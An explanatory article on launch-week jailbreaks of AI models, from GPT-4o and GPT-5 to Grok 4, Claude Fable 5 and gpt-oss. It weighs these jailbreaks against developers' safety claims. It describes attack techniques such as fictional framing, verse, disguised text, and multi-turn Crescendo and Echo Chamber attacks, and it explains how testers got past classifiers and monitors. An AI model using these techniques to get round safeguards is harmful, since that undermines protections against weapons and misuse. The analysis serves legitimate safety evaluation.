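# Public jailbreaks of newly released AI models and the safety claims they tested

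## Launch safety claims, safeguards and jailbreaks

OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its most capable model, on 13 May 2024 at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time. At 2:29 p.m., a hobbyist known as Pliny the Prompter posted a jailbreak for it on the social network X. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give output its safeguards should block. Anyone could paste Pliny's short text into ChatGPT to get answers OpenAI had trained the model to withhold. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), the jailbreak got GPT-4o to write explicit song lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray image, neither of which is much of a public danger.

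After many large AI launches, outsiders test the developer's safety claims within hours or days. Developers make these claims in a blog post and usually also in a system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and claimed it was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Two days later Alex Albert, a student at the University of Washington, posted a jailbreak that got past GPT-4's content filters.

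The claims have since grown more ambitious. Some developers now warn that their strongest models might help someone carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and say new safeguards make this harder. Whether a jailbreak disproves such a claim depends on which safeguard it bypassed and exactly what the developer claimed.

### The layers a request passes through

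The oldest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Its weakness, Kumari writes in *Explained*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, is that the developer wants the model to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them, and these goals conflict. A refusal is a learned response to certain kinds of text, so an attacker who rewords the request may get a different response. Researchers in Italy got past the internal controls of 31 AI systems by wrapping harmful requests in poetic language, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. The article adds that all the leading companies build their guardrails with the same basic techniques, which would explain why one trick works on so many systems, though the count of 31 does not show how often the method worked on each system.

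Some developers add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests to a model and its answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic added a set called Constitutional Classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of safeguards. It trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless CBRN conversations, and they check both user input and model output in real time. Classifiers don't have to follow the user's instructions, so they avoid the conflict that weakens refusal training. However, they also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. A developer can get more protection by accepting more false positives, as Anthropic openly did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It tuned the classifiers "conservatively" and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

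The last layer works after the model has answered. The developer checks stored traffic for signs of misuse, warns or bans accounts, and repairs the other layers. At the launch of ASL-3, Anthropic listed offline classifiers, partnerships for sharing threat intelligence, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. It also said that its engineers respond to a jailbreak by generating similar synthetic ones and training a new classifier on them. For Fable 5 and models of similar strength, it required all traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that span many requests. How strictly developers use bans is less clear. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that he had received his "fair share of warnings" but that no provider had ever banned him.

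Developers layer several imperfect safeguards so that one failure is not enough for a jailbreak to succeed, an approach they call defence in depth. Each common type of jailbreak attacks these safeguards at a different point.

Role-play, fictional framing and verse target the model's refusal training. If the system has an output classifier, it still checks the answer, and instructions for a weapon look much the same whichever character the model was playing. Where refusal training is the only safeguard, as when someone downloads a model and runs it privately, a good fictional framing may be enough to jailbreak the model.

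Odd spellings, coded language and translation can disguise a request that the model can still understand. This can get the request past an input classifier, and sometimes past refusal training too. An output classifier can still catch the answer unless the attacker also gets the model to disguise it.

An attacker can spread a request over several messages so that none looks suspicious on its own. Microsoft researchers described an attack called Crescendo, which begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards restricted content. Kumari reports Microsoft's finding that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Pliny said a similar method, splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, worked best against Claude Fable 5 within 48 hours of its launch, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). Single messages give a classifier little evidence of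 these attacks, while a user's whole history gives more, which is presumably why Anthropic wanted the 30 days of data.

Launch-week jailbreaks almost never test that monitoring. A hobbyist who posts a success under a known name has no reason to hide from the developer, and can get around a ban with a new email address. Someone who wanted weeks of help with a weapon would have to go unnoticed the whole time. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was "likely impossible" and that it aimed to make those that remain "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before wide use. Refuting that claim would take evidence that someone kept using a jailbreak at scale without the company noticing, which a screenshot from the first day can't provide.

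### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. The distinction matters most for weapons, because making one requires a sequence of correct answers about materials, equipment, handling and troubleshooting. A jailbreak that yields only one of those answers leaves the other questions unanswered.

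Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement describes universal jailbreaks as systematic attacks with which someone can "consistently extract long chains of workflow-enhancing CBRN-related information". To prove that a jailbreak is universal in this sense, a tester must show that it keeps working when the question changes ("consistently") and that the answers together form something useful ("chains").

Jailbreakers use "universal" more loosely. When VentureBeat asked Pliny for his favourite jailbreaks in 2024, he named one for Claude Opus and praised "how universal that jailbreak is", apparently meaning that it worked on many kinds of request. A technique can do that and still give shallow or wrong answers on every subject. Working on many models, as the Italian poems did, is a separate property. It is worrying for the industry, but a technique that extracts the same single fact from 31 systems is still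 narrow.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed replacing the two categories with a scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a score for "capability scope" that runs from zero to three. A jailbreak scores zero if it works for one action or target and cannot be adapted to others, and three if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Scores rise with breadth, whereas Anthropic's definition is based on depth within one field, so a jailbreak could score high on the scale without meeting the definition. The scale covers only cyber misuse, and the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 while it takes comments until 21 December. Scope is one of four scores in the framework, and the Forum gives more weight to how much a jailbreak adds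 to an attacker's abilities.

A single striking answer reported in launch week could come from either a narrow jailbreak or a universal one. To show that a jailbreak is universal, its finder has to try the same technique on a range of requests in the class, preferably ones chosen by someone else, and report how many failed.

### Four kinds of launch claim

Launch announcements contain several kinds of statements, and a finding that disproves one may not affect another. Anthropic's post on Claude Fable 5 includes most of these kinds.

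Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use", without giving a number or stating a limit. In the same post, it concedes that some jailbreaks will probably always exist, so it must have meant roughly that the remaining risk is acceptable. To contradict that, a critic would have to show serious harm, or an easy, repeatable way to cause it. The wording suggests a stronger claim, that nobody can get harmful output from the model, which one verified jailbreak would contradict.

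Anthropic wrote of a set of cyberattack tests that "our classifiers prevent Fable from making any progress on these tasks". But it noted in the caption to the accompanying graph that the evaluations "did not involve attempts to evade safeguards". The result therefore applies only to users who don't try to get around the safeguards, and a jailbreak can't contradict it.

Safety claims that compare a model with earlier ones are easier to defend. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards gave it "greater resistance to jailbreaks than our previous generally accessible models". Its evidence was an internal test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to get a short offensive cyber task done, and could restart or rewind whenever a safeguard blocked it. Anthropic noted that the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real use, and that one of the older models, Opus 4.6, had no blocking cyber safeguards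 at all, which makes it easy to beat. An outside partner, unnamed in the post, also found Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cyber queries the most robust it had tested. In the partner's single-message tests, the model complied with no harmful requests, whether or not the partner used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

A single jailbreak does not contradict a claim that a new model is safer than an older one, since the same attack may work more often on the older model. A side-by-side test would contradict the claim if the new model did no better against the same requests, attacks and effort. OpenAI also made a comparison when it said that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to disallowed requests on its internal tests. Albert's prompt proved that GPT-4 could be jailbroken, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim.

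Anthropic said that an external bug bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Later jailbreaks cannot make this statement literally false; only a miscount or an unreported success could. They can, however, weaken readers' inference that such jailbreaks are very rare. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is *e*^(−1000*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.003. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one discovery every 330 hours or so. This estimate assumes that the testers were as skilled and motivated as later attackers.

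Anthropic gave the 1,000-hour figure in its discussion of cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that produced chemistry answers would not directly test it. In the same passage, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief initial window. People tend to omit this caveat when they repeat the figure, though it was a better warning than the figure's limited scope.

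A safety claim limited to one domain excludes some failures in advance, and the 2025 ASL-3 announcement is the clearest example. Anthropic described the new measures as "narrowly focused" on CBRN weapons, and specifically on long, end-to-end work that adds to what a person could already do without a language model. The measures were not aimed at problems unrelated to CBRN, jailbreaks that are not universal, or single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic also wrote that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks. Getting the model to produce malware, drug recipes or one correct fact about a nerve agent would therefore not contradict this claim. Contradicting it would take one technique that reliably drew out a long series of CBRN answers, and those answers would have to give real help beyond what a person could get from other available sources.

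Domain-limited claims are the most honest kind, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to test. A hobbyist can check a categorical promise in an afternoon. Checking the ASL-3 claim means producing dangerous material and having someone with the right training judge it. A responsible finder would then withhold most of that material from the public.

### Who publishes jailbreaks, and what they gain

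Pliny, now better known as Pliny the Liberator, is the most familiar name in launch-week jailbreaking, though he remains anonymous. He told VentureBeat in 2024 that he intensely disliked being told he couldn't do something, that he considered guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors", and that public jailbreaking was a service to the companies. He also did paid contract work, including some red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to test it). Infobae reports that he has received money from the investor Marc Andreessen and worked with OpenAI on its safeguards. It also cites TIME magazine's account that he began to publish after several companies ignored his private warnings. His conviction seems genuine, but quick success against a famous model is also good advertising. Both give him reason to work fast and to describe his results as broadly as possible.

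His Discord server, BASI, dates from May 2023, and Infobae put its membership above 20,000 in June 2026. It is one of several such groups. David McCarthy, a 34-year-old in San José, California, runs another with almost 9,000 members, according to To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. Some AI companies funded HackAPrompt, a public jailbreaking contest that drew 30,000 entrants in a year. Its winner, Valen Tagliabue, spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic on the limits of its Claude models. He reports his discoveries to the developer so that it can fix the flaws, according to LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*. The same article describes others who jailbreak models out of curiosity, irritation with the filters, or darker motives.

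People with malicious aims have little reason to publish jailbreaks in launch week. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that Open Measures, a firm that monitors online threats, found would-be users discovering jailbreaks on 4chan, developing them together on Discord, advertising them on X and selling them on Telegram. The Indian Express notes that some people who find a new jailbreak keep it to themselves so that companies won't fix it. The public record therefore leans towards people who gain from attention, and a launch week without published jailbreaks is weak evidence that nobody has jailbroken the model.

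Hobbyists usually report a jailbreak in a post on X with a few screenshots and sometimes the prompt. If they include the prompt, anyone can try it until the developer blocks it. Screenshots alone leave out the failed attempts. If the answer is about a weapon, the hobbyist normally obscures it, so readers cannot tell whether it was correct.

Security vendors usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. In July 2026 Cisco, which sells security products, reported that its researchers had drawn biological-weapons information from major chatbots within five turns and that no model was fully resistant. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) gave attack success rates as high as 88%. Such tests are more systematic than a handful of screenshots, but the vendor picks the requests and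 decides what counts as a harmful answer, and news reports feature the highest rate. The vendor also has a commercial interest in alarming results, which can lead customers to buy its products.

Academics gain publications from jailbreaks and usually describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, though their papers tend to appear long after launch week. They are not always fully independent. Matt Fredrikson, who told The Indian Express that determined people can get past guardrails "sometimes without significant effort", is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief executive of Gray Swan AI, a start-up that helps companies secure AI systems. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers behind the poetry attack, co-founded an AI company, Dexai. These connections don't make the findings wrong, and other laboratories can check the poetry result.

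Competitors have the most obvious motive to publicize a jailbreak, since a rival's embarrassment may win them customers. They also have the staff and computing power to test models properly, and a reason for restraint, because their own models are probably vulnerable to similar attacks. Microsoft, which sells its own AI products, presented its Crescendo attack as exploiting a general weakness of language models. A competitor's finding deserves the most trust when the company runs the same attack on its own model and publishes enough detail for a neutral party to repeat the test.

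Government testers have begun to publish too. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots after initial refusals. The GAO has no competing product to sell, but it answers to legislators who are deciding whether to regulate. Information "for" an attack can also mean anything from a public map to a working plan, so the content the GAO obtained needs the same scrutiny as in any other test.

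## GPT-5, Grok 4 and later models from OpenAI, xAI and Google

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default ChatGPT model for free and paying users. Three security firms claimed to have got past its safeguards within about a day. NeuralTrust and Tenable each got it to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and reported that GPT-5 resisted them less well than the older GPT-4o.

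OpenAI had just announced a new way of training models to handle dangerous requests, and news reports contrasted the bypasses with that announcement. Whether the bypasses contradict the announcement depends partly on which GPT-5 model each firm attacked. A router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers and for which OpenAI made stronger safety claims.

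### OpenAI's claims at launch

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that the model "advances the frontier on safety". It based this on a new training method, which it credited with "stronger robustness to ambiguous intent, and fewer unnecessary overrefusals". Both claimed improvements concern requests whose purpose is unclear, such as a question about viruses that could come from a student or from someone planning an attack. The post does not mention jailbreaks.

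OpenAI made its weightier claims about biology. It treated gpt-5-thinking as "High capability" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, and described the extra safeguards as a precaution. It also reported "5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners like the CAISI and UK AISI", meaning the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

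OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the 5,000 hours as the total for all the company's red-teaming campaigns, although the post reads as if testers spent them on biological risk. The more than 400 outside testers and experts also worked on violent attack planning and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for the model to read. The two biological campaigns for which OpenAI gives hours total about 460, though it ran others without giving a figure. The card's overall total has also changed. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quoted it as more than 9,000 hours, while the current text gives more than 5,000.

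OpenAI claimed almost no improvement on jailbreaks in general. It used StrongReject, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that inserts known jailbreaks into requests a model should refuse. An automated grader then scores the answers. OpenAI reported the share of answers that were not unsafe, and the table gives the remaining share as the attack success rate.

| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
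|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking "generally performs on par with OpenAI o3", its previous reasoning model, and that gpt-5-main was "close to parity with GPT-4o". The two new models differ far more from each other than from their predecessors. For requests about non-violent crime, known jailbreaks worked about one time in 15 on gpt-5-main and one in 200 on gpt-5-thinking.

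Microsoft, whose computers OpenAI used to train GPT-5, also tested gpt-5-thinking before launch. Its red team found the model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks, but warned that tailored attacks over several messages might occasionally succeed. It said these attacks took a lot of effort and generally produced output of moderate severity at most. OpenAI published this warning in the system card on launch day, and the attacks that made the news that week took several messages.

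### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI calls the new method safe completions. Under the earlier method, refusal training, the model assesses the request and then either complies or declines. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the weakness of this earlier approach with a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when they worded the question as a dry technical calculation, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

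Safe-completion training is based on whether the model's answer is safe, rather than whether the request is. In the first of two stages, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the safety policy for that subject, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains GPT-5 on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the request, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. It learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give only general guidance where detail would be risky, and to refuse the rest with an explanation and safer alternatives.

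The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a detailed answer to the fireworks question is as helpful as possible (*h* = 1) but breaks the policy fairly badly (*s* = 0.2), so it scores 0.2. A general answer that stays within the policy (*s* = 1) and helps somewhat (*h* = 0.6) scores 0.6. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless (*h* = 0.1), so it scores 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show why training favors the general answer. In its reply, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

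OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime. The model may now discuss in broad terms a subject such as how thieves steal cars, but not in enough detail to make the crime materially easier. If a user states a harmful aim, the model should refuse even the broad version. It is not supposed to give dangerous detail even to a user with a good motive.

In theory, this approach should weaken jailbreaks that rely on a pretext, since harmful instructions should get the same low safety score whether they appear in a story or a list. The published tests give moderate support. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic and had an AI model grade the answers. The thinking version of GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests (which have both legitimate and harmful uses) and by 10 on malicious ones.

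GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the researchers also compared two models that differed only in that training. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests but made little difference on malicious ones, and it slightly reduced safety on malicious requests about crime. Much of GPT-5's advantage over o3 on malicious requests may therefore come from something other than safe completions.

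GPT-5's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 requests related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. On 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, human reviewers using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. Those 2,000 requests came from everyday traffic, not from researchers trying to break the model.

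### The Molotov cocktail jailbreaks

Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, described NeuralTrust's attack on the day after launch. Echo Chamber is the firm's name for planting suggestive material early in a conversation and then getting the model to build on its own replies. NeuralTrust combined this with fiction. Over three messages, without the user openly asking for a weapon, the model went from harmless sentences to a survival story, and then to a step-by-step description, which the firm redacted, within the story.

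The evidence is one successful jailbreak on one topic. Jordà tested by hand, gave no count of failed attempts, and described the results as qualitative, so there is no attack success rate. SecurityWeek quoted the firm as describing "controlled trials", which suggests more systematic testing than the post reports. NeuralTrust tested gpt-5-chat, which is probably the fast model that handles most ChatGPT questions, though Jordà doesn't specify. If so, it is the easier model to jailbreak by OpenAI's own figures, and Microsoft's remark about effort would not apply to it, because Microsoft tested gpt-5-thinking.

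Tenable reported getting a full Molotov recipe from GPT-5 with four questions, within 24 hours of release. Its researchers posed as a history student and moved gradually from the weapon's history to how to make it, a version of the Crescendo attack that Microsoft researchers had described. They published screenshots of the conversation.

Tenable's pretext closely resembles a case OpenAI had anticipated. Yuan and colleagues list asking for a historical description of a bomb recipe as an example of a dual-use request. With safe-completion training, GPT-5 should have supplied the history and left out the instructions. If the screenshots are accurate, the training failed on a kind of request its designers had in mind, so this result is more informative than NeuralTrust's, even though the trick was simpler. It does not show that safe completions work less well than refusals, because Tenable did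 not try the same questions on o3 or GPT-4o.

Tenable also overstated OpenAI's claim. On 11 August it wrote that OpenAI had described GPT-5's prompt-safety technology as significantly more sophisticated than that of earlier models. OpenAI called its approach "more nuanced" in the launch post and in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, and did not use Tenable's phrase in either. Three days later, Cyber Daily's *OpenAI's GPT-5 tricked into providing instructions to make incendiary device* (2025) put "significantly more sophisticated" in quotation marks and presented it as GPT-5's own claim.

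Both firms had something to sell, and their posts ended with promotion. NeuralTrust recommended red-teaming and an "AI gateway", and Tenable advertised its AI Exposure product. Their commercial interest doesn't mean the conversations were fake, and each firm claimed to have obtained only one type of output. SecurityWeek calls Molotov instructions a common test to prove a jailbreak. They suit that purpose because they are plainly forbidden but widely known, so publishing a success reveals little.

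### SPLX's comparison with GPT-4o

SPLX, which sells testing and protection for companies' AI systems, was the only one of the three to compare GPT-5 with an older model. Its *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports scores for both models with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), with a short generic safety prompt, and with SPLX's own "hardened" prompt. Higher scores are better.

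| Setting | Model | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | GPT-5 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| No system prompt | GPT-4o | 29 | 82 | 20 | 0 |
| Basic prompt | GPT-5 | 57 | 43 | 57 | 43 |
| Basic prompt | GPT-4o | 81 | 52 | 95 | 72 |
| Hardened prompt | GPT-5 | 55 | 55 | 52 | 67 |
| Hardened prompt | GPT-4o | 97 | 94 | 98 | 99 |

Security here covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, while safety covers harmful content and misuse. Business alignment measures whether a model stays on its assigned subject and avoids promoting competitors. A model without instructions has no information about its subject or its owner's competitors, which probably explains why both models scored close to zero on this in the first setting. The widely quoted overall score of 11 for the "raw" model therefore combines results on dangerous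 behaviour with results on a test it had almost no chance of passing.

SPLX does not explain two odd results. Adding the basic safety prompt to GPT-4o cut its security score from 82 to 52. SPLX's hardened prompt slightly lowered GPT-5's overall and safety scores, although the firm claimed that its hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". SPLX also does not say which GPT-5 model it tested or how it graded the answers, so an outsider could not repeat the test.

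Still, OpenAI's system card gives some reason to think SPLX found a real weakness. OpenAI reported there that gpt-5-main had become worse at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. Protective prompts depend on this ability, so they would help such a model less. OpenAI also reported that gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on several kinds of disallowed content, two of them by statistically significant margins, although it did better on requests about crime.

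SPLX also got GPT-5 to comply with a harmful request by disguising the request with extra characters and presenting it as a decoding puzzle. SPLX's chief technology officer, Ante Gojsalic, told CyberScoop that the model's performance was "terrible" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run tests "which are not industry relevant". CyberScoop also reported that outside researchers had found weaknesses in GPT-5 that developers had already patched in older models. If so, rerunning old attacks before release would have revealed them.

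Other organisations introduced errors when they repeated the scores. The United Nations University wrote that GPT-4o achieved "97% safety when hardened versus GPT-5's 55%", but those are the overall scores, which include business alignment. It also reported that GPT-5 with basic safety measures failed 43% of the business-alignment tests, but 43% was the model's score, so it would have failed about 57%.

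No independent check of the three firms' outputs appears in the published accounts. Neither SC Media nor the OECD repeated the attacks they covered. SC Media, in *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, presented the three claims together and asked OpenAI for comment. The OECD, in *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), logged NeuralTrust's finding in its AI incident monitor, with a summary it labelled as AI-generated.

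OpenAI did not dispute the findings in its statements to SC Media and CyberScoop. A spokesperson said the company was "continually improving safeguards" against jailbreaks and pointed to the StrongReject results. Those results were a weak answer to NeuralTrust and Tenable, because StrongReject uses jailbreaks already in circulation, while both firms built up their requests over a conversation. Tenable wrote that OpenAI was implementing fixes but did not name any.

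### Whether the bypasses touched the biological safeguards

None of the three firms reported getting biological-weapons information out of GPT-5. The attacks seeking Molotov cocktail instructions almost certainly never reached the safeguards OpenAI had built against giving out biological-weapons information.

Those safeguards include two monitors that run during conversations with gpt-5-thinking or its smaller version. A fast classifier checks whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares the answer with OpenAI's list of biological threat information to determine whether the user may see it. A conversation about petrol bombs should not reach the reasoning model. OpenAI described the monitors as covering only the thinking models, so NeuralTrust's target probably had neither.

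OpenAI wrote in the system card that, with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model", its boldest claim about this part of the system. Those pathways are helping novices to make and use known biological threats, and helping experts to create or modify them. OpenAI also acknowledged in the card "a risk of previously unknown universal jailbreaks being discovered after deployment". It considered the risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, and because it could ban people who looked for them and quickly fix any that became public.

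The best evidence on this claim comes from OpenAI's own tests. Biologists with red-teaming experience had written a set of prompts to get forbidden information out of the model. With training as its only protection, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of them, against 17.1% for o3. The topic classifier caught 96% of biology conversations in its own test, and the reasoning monitor caught about 84% of dangerous answers in a deliberately difficult set. If the three failed independently, about 1.5% of the biologists' prompts would get a harmful answer through:

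0.079 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 0.015

This is only a rough guide. The test set is difficult, so the monitor would probably perform better in ordinary use. But the layers may not fail independently, since an attacker can design one disguise to get past both the model and the monitor.

OpenAI also paid 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks through the API. In about 380 hours they reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained specific information of practical use for a biological weapon, and said its monitor would have blocked all three. FAR.AI, an outside safety organisation, spent 80 hours testing the system and found one possible way past the monitors, but the answers this produced were much poorer. On a platform run by Gray Swan, red-teamers submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts, a success rate of just under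 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, found that the monitor would have blocked 58, and attributed the other two to grading errors.

The UK AI Security Institute got furthest, after OpenAI gave it early access and non-public details of the monitors. It found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the output of all but one, which evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it was patching that jailbreak, and that an ordinary user developing it would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban.

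OpenAI disclosed on launch day that experts with inside information had got past all its biological safeguards. This is much more relevant to its main safety claim than a petrol-bomb recipe, yet neither SC Media nor CyberScoop mentioned it in their reports on the jailbreaks. How reassuring OpenAI's explanation is depends on whether its account monitoring works as described. The Institute's finding does not show whether it does, because the testers had no reason to avoid detection.

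### Grok 4 and the reuse of attacks

NeuralTrust had already bypassed the safeguards of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025. It did so 48 hours after the model's public debut, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak*. The firm combined Echo Chamber with Crescendo over several messages and again obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail. For GPT-5, it replaced Crescendo with storytelling. SPLX also reported that Grok 4 and two Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, had similar weaknesses to its disguised-text attack.

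NeuralTrust jailbroke GPT-5 in 24 hours partly because it already had a method, introduced in June, and a test topic that had worked on another model. It spent most of that time adapting them. The 48 hours it took to jailbreak Grok 4 don't show that Grok 4 was the harder target, because the firm used different versions of the attack and reported no failure rates.

The two results suggest that multi-message attacks carry over from one developer's models to another's. However, both are about petrol bombs, so they don't amount to a universal jailbreak.

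### GPT-5.5

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 system card that it was releasing the model "with our strongest set of safeguards to date". Before release, it red-teamed the model for advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

This claim, like Anthropic's claims comparing Fable 5 with its older models, needs a side-by-side test. SPLX's comparison came closest to one for GPT-5. A useful repeat for GPT-5.5 would have to name the exact model, keep all the monitors working and publish the grading.

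GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI generally relied on GPT-5.5's safety results for Pro, and tested Pro separately only where it judged that the extra computing power could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. A jailbreak of Pro might therefore target a setting that OpenAI had not tested directly.

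## Open-weight models: gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Kimi

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, then run and modify the model on their own hardware. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the smaller model runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory, while the larger one needs 80 GB. Pliny the Liberator had announced a jailbreak by 6 August.

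The classifiers, stored records and account bans that OpenAI can use on ChatGPT don't come with a downloaded model. Someone who runs gpt-oss at home gets its refusal training and any protections they add, and a malicious user will add none. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the models "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". It called the document a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems around the models.

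A jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will always work on it, because nobody has to install the more resistant version a developer might train next. But an attacker who can retrain an open-weight model doesn't need a jailbreak, since a little extra training (fine-tuning) removes the refusals altogether. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so anyone without that skill can often download one, though removing refusals from the largest models can make them less capable. A launch-day jailbreak therefore mainly helps people who can't fine-tune the model and don't want to wait for someone else to do it.

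### What OpenAI claimed about gpt-oss

In the model card, OpenAI described the gpt-oss models as "relatively robust to known jailbreaks". Some press coverage called them "jailbreak-proof", a phrase that does not appear in the card. OpenAI based its description on StrongReject, the benchmark of known jailbreaks it also used for GPT-5, and said the models performed similarly to its hosted model o4-mini. The table gives the attack success rates implied by the StrongReject scores.

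| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Violence | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Sexual content | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

OpenAI also reported that gpt-oss was worse than o4-mini at putting the system prompt ahead of what users ask. In one test, a user tried to make the model say a phrase that the system prompt had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. This weakness matters more for an open-weight model, because companies that build services on it have to supply their own protection, and a system prompt is the easiest kind to add. OpenAI acknowledged that these companies might find it harder to block jailbreaks with a system prompt, but said they could fine-tune the model to resist them.

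OpenAI came closest to a sweeping promise in its launch announcement, where it wrote that gpt-oss offered developers the same safety standards as its recent proprietary models. The claim is defensible if it refers to the models' scores on internal tests, but misleading as a description of the protection around them, because OpenAI's hosted models are also protected by monitoring and account bans.

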